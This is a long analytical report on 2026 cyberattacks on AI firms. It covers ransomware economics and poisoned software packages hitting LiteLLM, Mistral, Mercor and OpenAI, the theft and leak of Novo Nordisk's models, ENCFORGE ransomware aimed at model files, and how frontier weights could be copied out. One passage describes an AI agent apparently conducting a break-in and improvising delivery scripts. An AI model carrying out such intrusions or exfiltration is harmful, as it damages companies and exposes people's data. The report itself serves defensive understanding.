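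At a 15% payment rate, an affiliate needs about seven victims for each one that pays. In the example above, buying access to seven victims at $3,000 each costs $21,000, about 2% of a $1 million ransom, so the price of access hardly matters. The affiliate's time matters much more. An attack with a 15% chance of bringing in $900,000 is worth $135,000 on average, so attacks that cost more than that in labour, tools and access lose money over the long run. A well-defended company can therefore be unprofitable to attack even if it could afford the ransom.

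The result is different when the expected payment is larger. Caesars paid $15 million, and 15% of an affiliate's share of that is about $2 million, enough to keep a skilled crew working for months. This is one reason expensive attacks on large companies continue alongside the cheap trade in bulk access.

### Arrests, sanctions and payment bans

Ferris's outlet, 0dayNews, reported two police cases against ransomware suspects in November 2026. Italy extradited Roman Khlynovskiy, who then appeared in a federal court in Tennessee. Prosecutors accuse him of attacking American hospitals and schools for INC and a related service, Lynx. In the other case, Ukrainian police and the FBI arrested four people over a ransomware organisation linked to $40.5 million in payments from at least 28 companies. The average was about $1.4 million per company, far above the median payment of $150,000 reported by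 Coveware.

Neither case seems to have slowed the groups that named Nvidia. The Gentlemen listed the company a day after the report of Khlynovskiy's extradition, and INC did so about two weeks later. Arresting one affiliate leaves the ransomware, the leak site and the other affiliates in place. Researchers think the operators of both services are in Russia or neighbouring countries, partly because The Gentlemen avoid victims there. The operators are therefore probably out of reach of Western police.

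Sanctions target ransom payments instead. The US Treasury can penalise a company for paying someone on its sanctions list even if the company did not know who would receive the money. In May 2024 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Dmitry Khoroshev, whom they named as LockBit's leader, which made paying LockBit legally risky. But groups can change their names, and a victim usually knows only the name on the leak site. The affiliate Silent Push tracked had worked for LockBit before working for The Gentlemen. A victim of The Gentlemen has no reliable way to identify the affiliate who will receive up to 90% of its payment.

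Britain plans to go further and ban some ransom payments. The ban would cover public bodies and the regulated owners and operators of critical national infrastructure, EconoTimes reported on 3 December 2026. Medium and large private organisations could still pay but would have to report ransomware attacks. In July 2025 the government also proposed that companies outside the ban tell officials before paying, so that officials could warn them if the payment might breach sanctions.

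The main argument for a ban is that criminals will lose interest in victims who cannot pay. This is most convincing where attackers choose their victims, and less so where an affiliate works through a list of vulnerable firewalls and finds out later who owns them. Even then, brokers would have reason to charge less for access to British public bodies, and buyers would have reason to skip them. One argument against the ban is that a hospital that cannot restore its systems may cause more harm by refusing to pay than by paying. A ban would also encourage some victims to pay in secret, and groups might turn to private companies that can still pay legally.

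Most chip designers and AI developers could still legally pay a ransom under Britain's proposed ban on ransom payments. Data centres are a possible exception, because Britain classed them as critical national infrastructure in 2024. Depending on which operators the final law covers, the ban could apply to a company that runs an AI developer's computers but not to the developer itself. The duty to report might matter more for technology firms, since officials cannot measure the ransom market when victims keep payments secret.

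### Do the groups choose well-defended firms?

Most of the evidence suggests that they break into whichever companies they can and then pursue the ones with money. For example, the firewalls on The Gentlemen's list had a flaw for which the manufacturer, Fortinet, released a fix in January 2025. Affiliates were sharing the list in chats that began ten months later. A company that had installed the fix promptly would probably not have been on the list, whatever it made.

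Ransomware attackers also seem to be getting in through exposed equipment more often. According to EconoTimes, the insurer Beazley found that attackers got in by exploiting an internet-facing service in 28% of the ransomware cases where it could identify the method, twice the share in the second quarter of 2026.

The victim's revenue matters at the next stage, when criminals buy access. In July 2021 the security company KELA examined forum posts by would-be buyers and found that those who worked with ransomware wanted victims with a minimum annual revenue of $100 million on average. This preference leads them to large companies, which often have bigger security teams, so the trade does reach some well-defended firms. Large companies also have more offices, subsidiaries and old devices, and an attacker needs only one outdated device. INC gained some access even to Accenture, which sells security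 services.

Data stolen in one attack can also help attackers get into another company. Check Point Research found that in April 2026 The Gentlemen broke into a British software consultancy and then used data from that attack against one of its clients, a company in Turkey. The client may have had better defences than the consultancy, but the attackers already had information about it and did not need a broker to sell them access.

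The ordinary ransomware trade would most plausibly reach a company like Nvidia through its partners. Some of Nvidia's thousands of partners will have an unpatched firewall or a password in an infostealer's files. An affiliate who gets in through one of these may not know whose documents are on the servers until after copying them. Naming the famous customer then takes no extra effort and may bring a much larger ransom than the partner could pay, as LockBit presumably hoped when it named TSMC. Nvidia can keep itself off the brokers' lists by maintaining its own equipment, but it can protect the files its partners hold only by sending them less data or checking how they store it.

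## Mistral AI and Mercor: attacks through shared software, 2026

A company can choose which partners receive its files, but it has less control over who writes the free software packages its developers use. In 2026 a group called TeamPCP hid credential-stealing code in hundreds of these packages. Its victims included Mistral AI, a French AI developer, and Mercor, an American startup that supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

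### How a poisoned package gets into a company

Developers typically list the packages a project needs, and an installer fetches them from a public registry, usually PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Each package can require others, so one request may bring in dozens. Unless the list fixes an exact version, the installer normally takes the newest one. Many companies also have build systems that assemble and test their software after every change, and these may download packages many times a day without anyone watching.

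An attacker who publishes a malicious version of a popular package can therefore get code onto machines at many companies within minutes. A developer's machine often holds keys to cloud services, keys for logging in to other computers, and access tokens for GitHub, where many companies store their code. The malicious code copies these credentials and sends them to the attacker. Many of them work without a password or second factor, as did the tokens stolen from Drift in 2025. The attacker can then copy every repository (a project's folder of code) that the developer could open, and search the code for more credentials.

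Some of the people who install a poisoned package maintain packages of their own. The attacker can use their stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of those packages, which infect more developers. TeamPCP automated part of this cycle with a worm called Shai-Hulud, according to Krebs on Security's *Two Alleged 'TeamPCP' Hackers Arrested in Australia* (2026). Unit 42's *Out of the Crypt*, citing Wired, puts the total at more than 20 attacks involving more than 500 pieces of software.

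AI developers use many of the same packages as other developers, but some packages made for AI work are especially useful to attackers looking for credentials. LiteLLM, for example, connects a program to more than 100 language models through a single interface, so a machine that runs it is likely to hold paid keys for several AI services.

### Mercor and the LiteLLM package

In March 2026, TeamPCP used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM. They were available for roughly 40 minutes, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. Developers and build systems download LiteLLM millions of times a day. At three million a day, there would be about 80,000 downloads in 40 minutes, though many would have been of older, clean versions. The security company CloudSEK later found that the attack had collected secrets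 from more than 2,500 organisations.

*TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) summarises what investigators at the security company Wiz saw next. TeamPCP ran the stolen keys through TruffleHog, a free tool for finding leaked secrets, to learn which still worked. Within 24 hours of confirming that a key worked, the group was listing the victim's cloud servers, databases and storage. It made little effort to hide, giving some of the resources it created there names such as "massive-exfil".

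Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, writers and other experts to produce data that AI developers use to improve their models. On 31 March it became the first organisation to publicly acknowledge being a victim of the LiteLLM attack. It described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Mercor said it had contained the incident and that an outside firm was investigating, but it did not say what the intruders had taken.

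The details come from a group using the name Lapsus$, which claimed about four terabytes of Mercor's data:

| Material | Amount claimed |
|---|---|
| Video interviews and identity documents, including passports | 3 terabytes |
| Source code | 939 gigabytes |
| User database | 211 gigabytes |

Lapsus$ published samples on its leak site that appeared to include Slack messages, records from an internal ticketing system, and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples suggest that the group had some of Mercor's data, but they don't show how much. Australian police later estimated that TeamPCP's whole campaign had led to the theft of at least 300 gigabytes, less than a tenth of what Lapsus$ claimed to have taken from Mercor alone. Either the police had not counted this theft or Lapsus$ exaggerated its size.

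The intruders reportedly got in with a stolen credential for Tailscale, a service that connects a company's computers over a private network. The LiteLLM malware could have copied that credential from an infected machine, which would explain how a compromised package led to the theft of passports and videos. Mercor has confirmed only the connection to LiteLLM.

Researchers doubt that this was the Lapsus$ that broke into Nvidia and Okta in 2022. Benzinga reported that several groups now occasionally use the name, and that the researchers thought TeamPCP or an associate had probably carried out the break-in. According to Particle.news' *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Breach Tied to LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack*, Lapsus$ claimed to be selling the data. No ransom figure or payment is publicly known.

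### What Mercor's customers stood to lose

Meta suspended its projects with Mercor indefinitely while it investigated, and some contractors on those projects could not log hours. OpenAI continued its projects but investigated whether the theft had exposed its proprietary training data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that Anthropic was also investigating and that a class action covered more than 40,000 people.

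The AI developers were worried about their instructions to hired experts as well as personal data. Those instructions can show which skills a developer wants its next model to have and how it tells a good answer from a bad one. A rival could use this information without copying any of the data. Mercor worked for several competing developers at once, so a single break-in could have exposed the plans of all of them. Reports that the thieves took customers' datasets or details of their secret projects were still unconfirmed in early April, and none of the three customers has publicly confirmed such a loss.

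Losing work from Meta may have cost Mercor more than a ransom would have, and it happened before anyone had established what the thieves had. An extortionist who steals from a supplier can exploit the supplier's fear of losing customers, because they may leave over a claim that nobody has checked.

### TeamPCP and its partners

TeamPCP became known in late 2025, but researchers at the security company Oligo linked it to computers used since 2020 for cryptojacking, which means mining cryptocurrency on other people's machines (Mascellino, 2026, *TeamPCP Traced Back to 2020 Cryptojacking Operation*). Austin Larsen of Google's threat-intelligence group told Krebs on Security that TeamPCP is a community of skilled individuals, not a structured gang. For months its members talked daily on a chat server with people from other extortion groups, including Fulcrumsec, which claimed an attack on Avnet,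 a large distributor of electronic components.

TeamPCP collected far more credentials than a small group could use, so it looked for partners to help make money from them. Unit 42 found that TeamPCP worked with the operators of the Lapsus$ leak site to extort companies over stolen data. TeamPCP also worked with Vect, a ransomware service, and one of Vect's affiliates claimed its own partnership with TeamPCP. The group resembles an initial access broker, except that it obtained access to thousands of companies at once and seems to have taken part in some of the extortion.

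Hartman knew of no confirmed ransomware attacks from the partnership with Vect as of 1 April, about a week after a forum post advertised it. The forum expelled Vect's operators in May.

On 13 May, TeamPCP published the worm's source code. It then offered $1,000 in the cryptocurrency Monero to whoever carried out the largest attack with the worm, and scored entrants by downloads of the packages they had poisoned. TeamPCP called the prize a "participation trophy", and the security firm Dataminr concluded that the contest was mainly for recruitment, because the group planned to buy any valuable access that entrants obtained.

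The contest supports the judgement of RAND's experts that even amateurs could attack AI companies with poisoned packages, because entrants needed a maintainer's stolen credentials but did not have to write the malware. Publishing the malware's code also makes later attacks harder to attribute, since finding Shai-Hulud on a victim's machine no longer points to TeamPCP.

Australian police charged two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, in August 2026. Police estimate that the campaign compromised more than 1,000 organisations and exposed more than 500,000 credentials (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). CloudSEK's figure of 2,500 for LiteLLM alone is higher, probably because it counts every organisation whose secrets the malware collected, whether or not anyone used them.

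Police estimate the cleanup cost at hundreds of millions of dollars. TeamPCP's earnings are unknown. One of the men is charged with dealing with criminal proceeds of $100,000 or more, but that figure is a legal threshold, so the true sum could be much larger.

### The attack on Mistral AI

On 11 May 2026, two days before TeamPCP released the worm's code, a version called Mini Shai-Hulud spread through more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* counts 404 malicious package versions. The best-known victim was TanStack, a collection of free website-building tools downloaded more than 177 million times a week. The attackers hijacked short-lived tokens used by the publishing systems of TanStack and other projects, so the malicious versions came out through the normal release process.

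The worm reached a Mistral developer's device and then published malicious versions of the packages that customers use to connect their software to Mistral's models. Mistral said in its advisory, *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026), that the npm versions did nothing harmful because they relied on a missing file. The PyPI version did work. When a program on a Linux machine loaded it, it downloaded a second program, disguised with the name of a popular AI library, that collected credentials in the background, so the attack on Mistral put its customers at risk within hours.

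Within days, an account using TeamPCP's name offered to sell what it said were about 450 of Mistral's internal repositories, totaling five gigabytes, for $25,000. The seller promised to sell to only one buyer, invited Mistral to be that buyer, and threatened to publish the files for free if nobody bought them within a week. The offer included no samples or technical proof, according to Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack*. It listed repository names such as "mistral-inference-internal", "chatbot-security-evaluation" and "pfizer-rfp-2025". The last appears to refer to a request for proposals from the drug company Pfizer.

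In a statement to BleepingComputer, quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, Mistral confirmed that attackers had compromised a system for managing its code. It said that the affected data was not part of its core repositories, and that the attackers had not compromised its hosted services, the user data it manages, or its research and testing environments. It did not confirm the number of repositories or say whether the published names were real.

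This is hard to reconcile with Mistral's advisory, which describes one infected device and "no impact on Mistral global infrastructure". Both can be true if the attackers used credentials from the device to access the code-management system and Mistral does not count that system as infrastructure. The advisory does not mention stolen repositories. Mistral closed its investigation on 14 May, two days after first publishing the advisory.

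### Were the files sold, and what was in them?

Nobody has publicly confirmed that TeamPCP sold the files or carried out its threat to publish them all. On 17 September 2026, someone posted an offer titled "Selling mistral.ai Source Code" on a criminal forum. Mistral denied that anyone had broken into its systems (Baba Aissa, 2026, *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*). The code on sale looked a lot like the May files, according to *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026).

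If it was the same code, someone still thought it could be sold four months later. A buyer might have been reselling it, or a member of TeamPCP might have kept a copy, since no one could enforce the promise of a single sale. Mistral's denial is consistent with both explanations, because neither requires a new break-in.

The files almost certainly did not include the weights of a large model. Five gigabytes across 450 repositories averages about 11 megabytes each, which is normal for code. Frontier models' weights take up terabytes. A very small model could fit into five gigabytes, but the seller would have had good reason to advertise it. Mistral also lets anyone download the weights of many of its models, so only the weights it keeps private would be worth stealing.

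It is less clear whether the files contained working credentials. The seller did not advertise any, and Mistral has not said. Developers often leave passwords and keys in code, as OpenAI's experience in the same attack shows. But Mistral knew about the break-in when the files went on sale and could replace its credentials, so any in the files would have been losing value while TeamPCP waited for a buyer.

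### What the low price shows

The $25,000 price is a sixth of the $150,000 median ransom that Coveware's clients paid in the second quarter of 2026, and about an eighth of what a thief asked for TSMC's staff records that November. Hackread reported that a week after the Mistral offer, TeamPCP asked $95,000 for 3,800 repositories stolen from GitHub. That is $25 per repository, compared with about $56 for Mistral's. TeamPCP may therefore have expected buyers to pay somewhat more for an AI developer's code, but neither sum is large for a company's internal software.

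These are asking prices, and TeamPCP said the one for Mistral's code was negotiable. The threat to publish weakened the offer, because anyone who did not mind others having the files could wait a week and perhaps get them free. Only Mistral itself and a buyer who needed to be the sole outsider with the code had a good reason to pay.

There may have been few buyers of the second kind. A rival AI developer would have to hide its use of the code from its own staff, its investors and the courts. It could also get much of what it might want legally, since Mistral already publishes versions of its software for running and fine-tuning models. Many of the other repositories, judging by their names, concerned dashboards, websites and particular customers' projects. Criminals could search the code for credentials and security flaws, but they would not need exclusive access to it.

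An intelligence service might want the code more, but it would be unlikely to accept an unproven offer on a public forum, and it could try to steal the code itself. The low price is therefore good evidence that TeamPCP expected little demand from the people it could reach, but weaker evidence that the code was worth little. It is even weaker evidence about the price of weights, which a buyer could run without understanding how Mistral's engineers work.

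TeamPCP may also have cared less about this sale than about its reputation. It was recruiting that week, and offering a famous AI company's code brought it attention from journalists and other hackers whether or not anyone paid. It also had hundreds of thousands of stolen credentials to work through, so it had little reason to spend weeks bargaining with one company.

### OpenAI and other AI developers

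On 13 May, OpenAI reported in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that the malware had infected two employees' devices and that attackers had then entered a limited number of code repositories the two could open. The attackers copied some credentials but no other information or code. OpenAI found no evidence that they had reached user data, production systems or intellectual property, or that anyone had misused the credentials.

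The repositories held signing certificates for OpenAI's apps on Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. Criminals had used certificates stolen from Nvidia in 2022 to disguise malware, and they could have used OpenAI's to make a fake ChatGPT app look genuine. OpenAI replaced its certificates and re-signed its apps. Cancelling the old macOS certificate immediately could have caused Macs to block genuine apps, so OpenAI gave users until 12 June to update.

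In the meantime, OpenAI arranged to block new notarisations under the old certificate. Macs check that a downloaded app is notarised before opening it. A fake app signed with the stolen certificate would not have been notarised, so Macs would have blocked it unless the user overrode the warning.

After attackers poisoned Axios, a widely used npm package, at the end of March, OpenAI had begun changing its employees' devices to block very new packages. The two infected devices had not yet received the change, which OpenAI said would have prevented the download.

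Google and the security company Elastic attributed the Axios attack to a North Korean group, not TeamPCP. But nobody had established how that group obtained the maintainer's publishing token, and TeamPCP's malware was collecting tokens of that type in the same weeks. If the token came from TeamPCP, criminals gave a state the access it used for the attack, intentionally or not.

Anthropic investigated what it might have lost through Mercor but has not reported infections on its own machines. The May attack also poisoned a package from Guardrails AI, which makes tools for checking models' outputs. In its Mistral offer, TeamPCP referred to an earlier attack involving Lightning AI, which provides software for training models. The data and AI company Databricks was investigating a claim against it at the start of April but had made no official statement.

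The attack on GitHub could have been the most damaging for AI developers, because many of them keep code there. A GitHub employee had installed a malicious code editor extension, and TeamPCP claimed to have taken at least 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories. GitHub said it had no evidence that the attackers had reached customers' repositories, according to The Hacker News (2026).

### Defences and the second attack on LiteLLM

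Waiting a day or two before installing new package versions is a simple defence that would probably have stopped most of these infections, because the registries removed each of the malicious versions below within hours. The times come from TechRepublic, Mistral's advisory, a copy of Mistral's notice in GitLab's *GHSA-jgg6-4rpr-wfh7* (2026), and LiteLLM's account of a second attack that October.

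| Malicious versions | Date in 2026 | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | March | About 40 minutes |
| Mistral's npm packages | 11 to 12 May | Two to three hours |
| Mistral's PyPI package | 12 May | Less than four hours |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | 21 October | About an hour and three quarters |

The delay also holds back urgent security fixes unless a company makes exceptions for them. Waiting works only if somebody else examines new versions in the meantime. Security firms do this routinely, and a researcher reported the October version of LiteLLM less than half an hour after it appeared. But attackers could write malware that stays inactive for a week.

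OpenAI also introduced software that checks where a new package came from and strengthened protection for credentials in its build systems. Unit 42 recommends similar checks, along with locking each package to an exact version and regularly replacing the secrets that build systems can read. Checking a package's origin would have helped less against the TanStack attack than one might expect, because the malicious versions came from the projects' own publishing systems.

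LiteLLM's maintainers paused new releases after the March attack while investigators led by Mandiant compared earlier versions with the original code. The investigators found no other malicious versions, and releases resumed on 31 March. Less than seven months later, an attacker poisoned the package again. The maintainers publicly set out the series of mistakes that preceded this second attack, and The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes them.

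On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to its platform for running AI agents. Staff quickly noticed and removed the file from view, but never cancelled the key. On 10 October, an unknown attacker used it to enter the platform and found a GitHub token that LiteLLM had provided so its agents could propose code changes. The token belonged to the account that owned all of LiteLLM's GitHub projects, and nobody had limited what it could do. The attacker used it to steal two engineers' tokens.

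A release of LiteLLM normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the office. Early in the week of 19 October, the company relaxed this rule so that it could publish fixes more often. After that, one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. On 21 October, the attacker started a release with the first engineer's token and approved it with the second's.

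## AI models held to ransom: Novo Nordisk and malware that attacks model files, 2026

In June 2026, a group called FulcrumSec demanded $25 million from Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic and Wegovy. TeamPCP had offered Mistral's code for $25,000 a month earlier. By FulcrumSec's own count, AI models and datasets made up about four-fifths of what it had taken. Novo Nordisk trains its own models to help find new drugs, though it isn't an AI developer, and FulcrumSec made those models a large part of its threat.

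FulcrumSec appeared in the autumn of 2025 and seems only to steal data. The security firm MOXFIVE had not seen the group encrypt any victim's files (Security Point Break, 2026). Paganini (2026), in *FulcrumSec Targets Novo Nordisk, Leaks Clinical and Research Data*, counts 25 victims that the group claimed in 2026. The group had listed 21 of them in one batch in April, and Novo Nordisk was by far the most prominent.

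### From two websites to the models

FulcrumSec says it broke in during March, using credentials that two Novo Nordisk teams had left in the code of their websites. Anyone can read this code, because a visitor's browser downloads it to display the page. One credential was an access token for hundreds of the company's GitHub repositories. The group copied the repositories and searched them for more credentials. It says it used those to reach the company's Microsoft and Amazon cloud services, its Okta accounts and its account at Hugging Face, a service where companies store and share AI models.

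The group says Novo Nordisk's security team noticed it in GitHub after about two weeks and in the Microsoft cloud after three, but left other stolen credentials working. It also says the team did not notice the intrusions at Okta and Hugging Face until the group contacted the company. *FulcrumSec Leaks Novo Nordisk Data After $25M Demand Goes Unpaid*, an article on DataBreaches.net, quotes a different estimate from the group, that the first GitHub credentials had worked for "a month or so". Novo Nordisk gave the site no further details, so this account of its response comes entirely from the group, which was trying to embarrass the company.

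The group wrote to the company's executives on 1 June. Representatives answered two days later from an anonymous email address, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Hacking Group Claims Major Hack of Novo Nordisk And Attempted Extortion*. The group provided a list of about 700,000 files, totalling 1.3 terabytes, and demanded $25 million. It later complained that the company had kept it talking for several weeks before going silent on 11 June, the day the company disclosed the breach, but by the group's own dates the talks lasted eight days.

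FulcrumSec then offered to keep some personal details private if the company gave it a final answer, and the company allegedly replied that it would not pay. In mid-June the group published 264 gigabytes of files, which it said included source code, drug compounds and manufacturing instructions. Information Age reports that the group also released three models as samples. One works with chemical structures, one with images of cells, and the third with chemicals and peptides, the class of molecule that includes Ozempic's active ingredient.

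The second leak, later that summer, was said to hold 30 models and 70 datasets, about 1.05 terabytes in all, according to Paubox. Nearly half of this was microscope images of stained cells, which researchers use to see how a compound affects cells. The remaining data would allow less than 20 gigabytes per model on average, far smaller than a frontier model. The two leaks add up to roughly the whole 1.3 terabytes, although the group said it was withholding personal records and files about factory machinery. Either those files take up little space or the group's figures are imprecise.

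| FulcrumSec's claim | What Novo Nordisk has said publicly |
|---|---|
| More than two months in its cloud and code systems | Confirmed unauthorised access to "a limited number of internal IT systems"; gave no dates |
| 1.3 terabytes copied | Confirmed that someone copied non-public data; gave no volume |
| Coded records of about 11,500 trial patients | Confirmed the theft of such records, without names; gave no number |
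| Contact details of doctors | Confirmed for some health professionals |
| 33 models and 75 datasets | Neither confirmed nor denied |
| The company refused to pay $25 million | Has not said whether it paid |

Novo Nordisk (2026) added that it had taken some internal systems offline and that its core business was running normally. The disruption may have been greater than this suggests, because on 5 June, six days before the announcement, Digi.no's *Novo Nordisk gjenoppbygger IT-systemer fra bunnen av* (2026) reported that the company was rebuilding IT systems from scratch after a security incident.

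A second attacker, calling themselves TheUSERS007, claimed to have entered Novo Nordisk's systems between 5 and 7 June and demanded $50 million. pharmaphorum's *Hacking ring seeks to extort Novo Nordisk after cyberattack* says this attack supposedly focused on AI assets. The company has not confirmed it. Accounts of the two attacks are easy to mix up. Paganini credits FulcrumSec with a list that includes a 16.7-gigabyte model, 407 megabytes of training data and the logs of 113 training runs. The list probably came from someone else, because it does not resemble FulcrumSec's own inventory, which includes half a terabyte of cell images.

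### The claim of three to five years

FulcrumSec put unusual effort into justifying its price. According to research by the security firm GuidePoint, cited in Uren (2026), *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations*, the group tells victims what it has taken, shows them the evidence and explains how it arrived at the ransom. It uses AI to analyse the stolen files and to write polished reports, which it also sends to researchers and journalists. After attacking the electronics distributor Avnet, the group claimed it had used an OpenAI key found in the stolen files to pay for ChatGPT's summary of them.

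The group told DataBreaches.net that a team of AI agents had analysed Novo Nordisk's private models. The group believed the stolen data could save a competitor three to five years of development. This estimate seems to cover everything the group took, including material on five undisclosed drug programmes, and not just the models.

AI agents could plausibly have done part of this work well, such as reading the models' documentation, running the models on sample inputs and describing what each one predicts. But to estimate the time saved, somebody would have to compare the predictions with laboratory results that weren't used to build the models, and then compare the models' performance with that of competitors' own models. Even a very good model would shorten only some stages of development, because a drug still has to go through clinical trials.

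FulcrumSec also undermined its own estimate. When it published the three sample models, it admitted that 99% of what the models could do was "over our heads" and that it would need to consult experts. By the second leak, it had raised its estimate of three to five years to "a decade of R&D". The group offered no new evidence for the higher figure, and it had an obvious interest in a high estimate.

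The files' authenticity is easier to check than their value. Reuters could not immediately verify the first leak, but Thomas Willkan of the cybersecurity firm Lab-1, who tracks the group, told Reuters that its claims were usually legitimate. The group's inventory includes more than 163,000 employee records, according to the HIPAA Journal's *Hackers Claim Responsibility for Novo Nordisk Cyberattack*, while Novo Nordisk has about 67,900 employees. The records may include former staff and contractors. The models have been available to download since the leaks, but no outside expert is known to have published a test of them.

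### Was there a buyer, and did publication do harm?

No sale is known. In June, FulcrumSec said it was exploring private sales of some of the data but would rather publish, because publication would do more to discourage future victims from refusing to pay. When it released the models, it said Chinese buyers had shown "a good deal of interest". It said it had decided, after talking to friends, that publishing was better than letting a laboratory in Suzhou have the data "for a few million dollars".

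Nobody has confirmed that these buyers existed. If they did, "a few million" is the closest figure to a market price in this case, a small fraction of the $25 million ransom. The gap would make sense, since the ransom was for keeping a whole research programme private, while a buyer would get files that it could not openly use and that the thieves might sell again. But a group that wants money does not usually turn down millions, so the interest may never have become a firm offer, or the group may have expected to earn more from later victims who had seen it carry out a threat.

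Publication ended any chance of selling the models exclusively to one buyer. Paganini points out that no payment or court order can recall the copies. He quotes the site Ransomnews, which argues that a model, unlike a customer database, does not lose value when it leaks. That is true for someone who downloads a working model, but much of a private model's value to Novo Nordisk lay in competitors not having it. The models will also become outdated as the company and its rivals train better ones.

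There is no public evidence that a competitor has used the models or that Novo Nordisk has lost a drug or a sale because of the leak. This is weak evidence that the leak was harmless, because a company using stolen models would hide it and any advantage in early research might take years to show up in a product. On 10 August, Novo Nordisk announced a partnership with Amazon's cloud business to speed up drug discovery with AI. The deal shows that the company was still investing in this work, but not how much damage the leak did.

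Novo Nordisk warned people whose details it might have lost to expect fraudulent emails, calls and WhatsApp messages. The company told trial patients in its *Incident update* that the stolen records could not identify them without further information, which the thieves did not get.

### ENCFORGE, malware aimed at model files

An extortionist can also threaten a model by making it unusable. In July 2026, the security company Sysdig found ransomware built for this and named it ENCFORGE. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026), the original report of 20 July, says that ENCFORGE looks for about 180 file types, including the main formats for model weights, training datasets and the indexes that AI systems use to search documents. Its help text shows attackers how to add more types, and the examples are also model files. This is good evidence that the developers had AI systems in mind, though the list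 also covers ordinary documents.

Sysdig attributes the attack to an operator it calls JADEPUFFER, which uses an AI agent to carry out break-ins. The agent entered a server running Langflow, a free tool for building applications on language models, through a flaw that had been public for more than a year. When it failed to download the ransomware to the right place, it wrote and corrected six scripts in about five minutes to deliver the file another way. Sysdig takes this change of plan as a sign that an AI agent was running the attack.

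ENCFORGE has no publicly known victim, and Clark reports no payment. The attack took place on a server that the same operator had entered before Sysdig's first report, and Sysdig had been able to watch it throughout. Text planted for the attacker to find during the earlier attack suggests that the server was a decoy. Labels in the commands indicate that the operator was tracking several targets, so there may be real victims who have not come forward.

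Clark's subtitle describes the ransomware as "built to destroy AI models", and Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* uses similar wording. Both descriptions go further than the technical findings. ENCFORGE encrypts files with a secret key, then locks that key with a second one built into the program. Only the attacker should have the private key needed to unlock it. A victim without a backup could therefore recover the files only if the attacker kept the private key and handed it over. The ransom note gives victims seven days to make contact before the attacker supposedly deletes the key.

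JADEPUFFER's previous attack was closer to real destruction because, according to Uren, the malware neither stored its encryption keys nor sent them to the attacker, so nobody could restore the files. The ransom note also asked for payment to a Bitcoin address copied from an example in the currency's documentation. ENCFORGE's design fixes the key problem, but nobody has publicly shown that the operator can supply a working key. Given this record, a victim would have little reason to trust the operator.

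### Destroying a model and leaking it

An attacker who encrypts or deletes the only copy of a model deprives the owner of its use but gives competitors nothing, whereas a leak leaves the owner able to use the model but unable to control who else does. ENCFORGE has no function for copying files out, and Sysdig saw no theft or leak site in this attack, so the operator was relying entirely on the victim's need to get the files back.

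That need is limited, because the owner can train the model again. Clark estimates that rebuilding a typical company's customised model costs $75,000 to $500,000 in computing and staff time. Sysdig sells protection against such attacks and does not show the calculation, so the figures are only a rough guide. The cost could be much higher if the company keeps several models on the same storage, or also loses the training data and has to collect it again.

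Suppose rebuilding a model would cost $500,000, including losses while it is unavailable, and the owner thinks there is an even chance that the attacker will send a working key. Paying is then worth at most $250,000. If the owner has a month-old copy and can redo the missing work for $40,000, the most it should pay falls to $20,000. An owner with an up-to-date copy has no reason to pay for a key.

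An intruder with an administrator's credentials can often encrypt or delete backups on the same network, so Clark recommends keeping copies offline or in storage that prevents anyone from changing them. This is simpler for a finished model than for a customer database, because the model's weights stay the same until somebody trains it further. A model still in training needs new copies regularly, and a large dataset can be expensive to store twice.

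ENCFORGE encrypts files, although extortion groups have generally moved from encryption to data theft, a change Uren attributes partly to better backups. ENCFORGE's operator presumably expects companies to protect their models less carefully than their business records. Clark gives no figures on how many companies back up their models.

Offline copies would not have helped Novo Nordisk against FulcrumSec, because the group threatened to publish the models, not to cut off the company's access to them. Such copies can increase the risk of theft, since a thief needs only one copy and each backup is another place to steal it from. A company can reduce this risk by encrypting the backup and keeping the key elsewhere, but it must then avoid losing the key.

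## Would criminals steal frontier model weights, and could they profit?

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that criminals have stolen a frontier model's weights. FulcrumSec took small, specialised models from Novo Nordisk, and the files TeamPCP offered from Mistral were almost certainly code. A developer might miss a theft or keep quiet about it, so one could have happened without becoming public. But extortion groups usually announce their famous victims, and a group that had a leading model would have good reason to publicise it.

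### Copying the file

The size of a weights file is the number of parameters (the model's learned numbers) multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. A model with a trillion parameters fills one terabyte at one byte per parameter and two terabytes at two bytes. A connection of one gigabit per second carries 125 megabytes a second, so it would move one terabyte in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

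Extortion groups already claim thefts at least as large as a frontier model's weights, including those at Novo Nordisk, Mercor and Foxconn. Some of their figures are probably inflated, but a group that can copy files unnoticed for days could copy a terabyte. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) argues that a thief could also compress the weights first to send less data. The size of the weights therefore protects them only if the developer monitors or restricts the data leaving its network.

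A data centre can directly limit theft by capping how much data leaves it. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes can leave, an attacker cannot take more than that. This holds whether the attacker got in with a stolen password or through an unknown software flaw. At 10 gigabytes a day, stealing a terabyte would take 100 days, even if the thief used the whole allowance and left none for answers to customers. A partial copy is worth far less than a complete one, so the thief would have to stay hidden throughout.

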